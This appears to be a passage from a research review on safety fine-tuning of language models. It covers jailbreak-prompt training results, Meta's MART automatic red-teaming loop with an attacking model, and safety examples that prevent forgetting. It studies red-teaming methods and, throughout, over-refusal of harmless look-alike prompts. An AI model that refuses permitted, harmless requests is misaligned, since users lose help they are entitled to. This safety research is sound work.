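| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% / 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% / 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% / 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% / 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training only on jailbreak prompts cut attack success from 11.5% and 20.1% in two models to between 1% and about 3%, but it also raised refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models had evidently learned to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, whatever they asked for. This over-refusal is a form of forgetting, because the models had previously answered most of these harmless prompts and the new data contained no examples of answering them. Control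 training on plain harmless prompts raised refusal of the look-alikes by at most 10 points, so fine-tuning in general was not the main cause. However, the control also lowered the 3B model's attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, so not all of the safety gain came from the jailbreak prompts.

Without mixing, the choice of prompts made little difference. Training on the hardest half of the prompts made the 8B model one point safer than training on a random half, but made the 3B model 0.2 points less safe. Attack success was already so close to zero that better selection could reduce it only slightly.

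Mixing look-alikes into the training data reduced refusal of look-alikes to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, still well above the starting level, while attack success rose by 2 to 6 points. On a second set of jailbreak prompts, the 8B model trained on the mixed random half was slightly less safe than before any fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 4.4% compared with 3.2%.

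In the mixed runs, training on the hardest half made the models safer than training on the random half, with attack success of 5.1% against 7.9% on the 8B model and 3.4% against 6.8% on the 3B model, but it also led to more refusals. Out of 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak, the 8B model trained on the hardest half would give 28 fewer harmful answers and wrongly refuse 190 more harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the balance towards safety without being better overall. They suggest, but did not test, that the milder prompts in the random half may teach a finer distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A developer might get the same shift without scoring prompts by mixing fewer look-alikes into a random half, but the experiment kept the ratio at one to one.

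The experiment compares the hardest half of the eligible prompts with a random half, not with the full set. Each training file contained every eligible prompt, with the hardest first or in random order, but the published results stop at the halfway point. Gupta and colleagues argue that the remaining prompts are too easy to add much. In the 8B model's easier half, 76% of the prompts had produced at most three harmful answers out of 64. Their argument is a reasonable guess, but the random half contained many such prompts and did nearly as well as the hardest half in the unmixed runs. Gupta and colleagues also chose the halfway point after looking at how the scores were distributed, and they report a single training run for each setting.

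### Attacks that change with the model

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts goes out of date as the model changes. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's multi-round automatic red-teaming, where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This method renews the attacks in every round, so it is closer to adversarial training than using a fixed list is. It is unrelated to the MART loss for image classifiers.

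The method uses two language models with 65 billion parameters, one to attack and one to defend. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacking model writes new prompts resembling those that worked in the previous round.
2. The defended model answers them.
3. Two scoring models rate each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Both models train on data selected by these scores.

The selection uses three thresholds. If the safety score s of an answer is below the first threshold, the prompt goes into the attacking model's training data. If s is above a second threshold and the helpfulness score h is above a third, the answer goes into the defended model's data:

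$$s < \theta_{\text{attack}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{train the attacker}, \qquad s > \theta_{\text{safe}} \;\text{and}\; h > \theta_{\text{help}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{train the defender}$$

The defended model therefore trains on prompts it handled well, and the attacking model trains on the prompts that the defended model failed. This is nearly the reverse of training on misclassified images. Hard prompts still influence the defended model indirectly, because the attacking model's later prompts resemble the ones that worked. In the first round, when few answers were good enough, the team also gave the defended model an extra safety instruction and trained it on the better answers that resulted.

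The helpfulness threshold works against over-refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training data. An answer that declined to help with tax evasion but explained legal ways to save tax scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and was used for training.

Over four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on the team's own test prompts fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8%. The same safety scorer produced these figures and selected the training data, so the model may partly have learned to score well on it. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The attacking model's success rate fell from about 30% in the first round to 10% in the fourth, and the team then stopped because new training data had become scarce.

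Ge and colleagues report that helpfulness hardly changed on one public test and fell by 3% to 4% on their own test between the first and last rounds. But both tests used ordinary harmless prompts, while the over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues found was worst on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ge and colleagues also varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6, and found that 0.8 and 0.4 worked best. Results were similar across the range, though, and selecting more data didn't always help. They didn't test training on the same number of randomly chosen answers, so it isn't clear how much the thresholds contributed.

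### Which safety examples prevent forgetting

Developers also fine-tune models for purposes unrelated to safety, which can make the models stop refusing harmful requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which safety examples best prevent this loss. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions with answers and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from a collection of 2,483 safe responses.

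In a preliminary test, they sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Fifty refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output more than fifty examples of any other kind. They then picked such refusals evenly from different categories of harm and compared this with random selection from the whole collection. The table gives the attack success rate on a public set of harmful prompts, which was about 58% with no safety examples.

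| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals spread over harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.73% | 46.94% |
| 100 | 38.67% | 31.42% |
| 150 | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 250 | 14.36% | 11.87% |
| 500 | 8.70% | 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 7.12% | 6.25% |

Selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples, where it lowered attack success by 7 points. With 500 or more, the difference was below one point. The number of examples mattered more than selection, since 250 random examples gave better protection than 150 chosen ones. But as the number of safety examples grew, so did refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A small, well-chosen set is therefore useful even to a developer with plenty of safety data.

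According to the paper's abstract, the method cut harmfulness by 41% using 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches a result from adding 100 examples to 20,000, which is a 0.5% increase, so the abstract appears to understate the added data tenfold.

The main experiment may also not measure much forgetting. "LLaMA 2 7B" normally refers to the version without safety training, which would have few refusals to forget, and the results include no score from before fine-tuning. A smaller test used models that already had safety training. With 50 added examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.14 with the chosen refusals and 1.28 with random ones for Llama 3 Instruct, and 1.31 and 1.47 for Qwen2.5 Instruct.

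Pham and colleagues got their gains from variety and from a clear demonstration of the behaviour to preserve, and did not rank examples by difficulty. Losch and colleagues suspected that variety also matters more than difficulty when choosing which images to attack.

### Over-refusal and lost clean accuracy

Over-refusal resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers. In both cases, training against attacks makes the model worse on unattacked inputs, and adding ordinary examples to the training data can recover some of the loss. But the comparison doesn't hold in several respects.

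Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer to two nearly identical inputs, because a slightly altered photograph of a horse still shows a horse. A jailbreak and a harmless prompt may also be nearly identical, but a language model should refuse the first and answer the second. Safety training therefore has to teach the model to ignore how a request is disguised while still noticing small differences in what it asks for. Training on jailbreaks alone provides no examples of those differences.

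The size of the loss isn't comparable either, because clean accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, while look-alikes are the harmless prompts most likely to be wrongly refused. The nearest equivalent is the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts, which rose from 4.5% to 32.0% when the 8B model trained on the hardest half. A refusal also differs from a classification error, because the model may still be able to answer the prompt well. The large drop in refusals after mixing suggests that the model had kept much of that ability.

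The most important difference between image classifiers and language models is how success is measured. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same answer has a robust accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that a language model is useful, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%.

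A fairer score would count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. If WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes were equally common and every error counted the same, the 8B model would handle 83% of them properly before fine-tuning, 57% after training on the hardest half, 73% with the hardest half mixed, and 81% with the random half mixed. None of the fine-tuned versions beats the original on this score. A harmful answer may be much worse than an unnecessary refusal, but it would have to be about seven times as bad on the 8B model, and four times as bad on the 3B model, for the hardest half to be a better choice than the random half in the mixed runs. Those ratios would be higher in ordinary use, where harmless prompts are far more common, though few of them look like jailbreaks.
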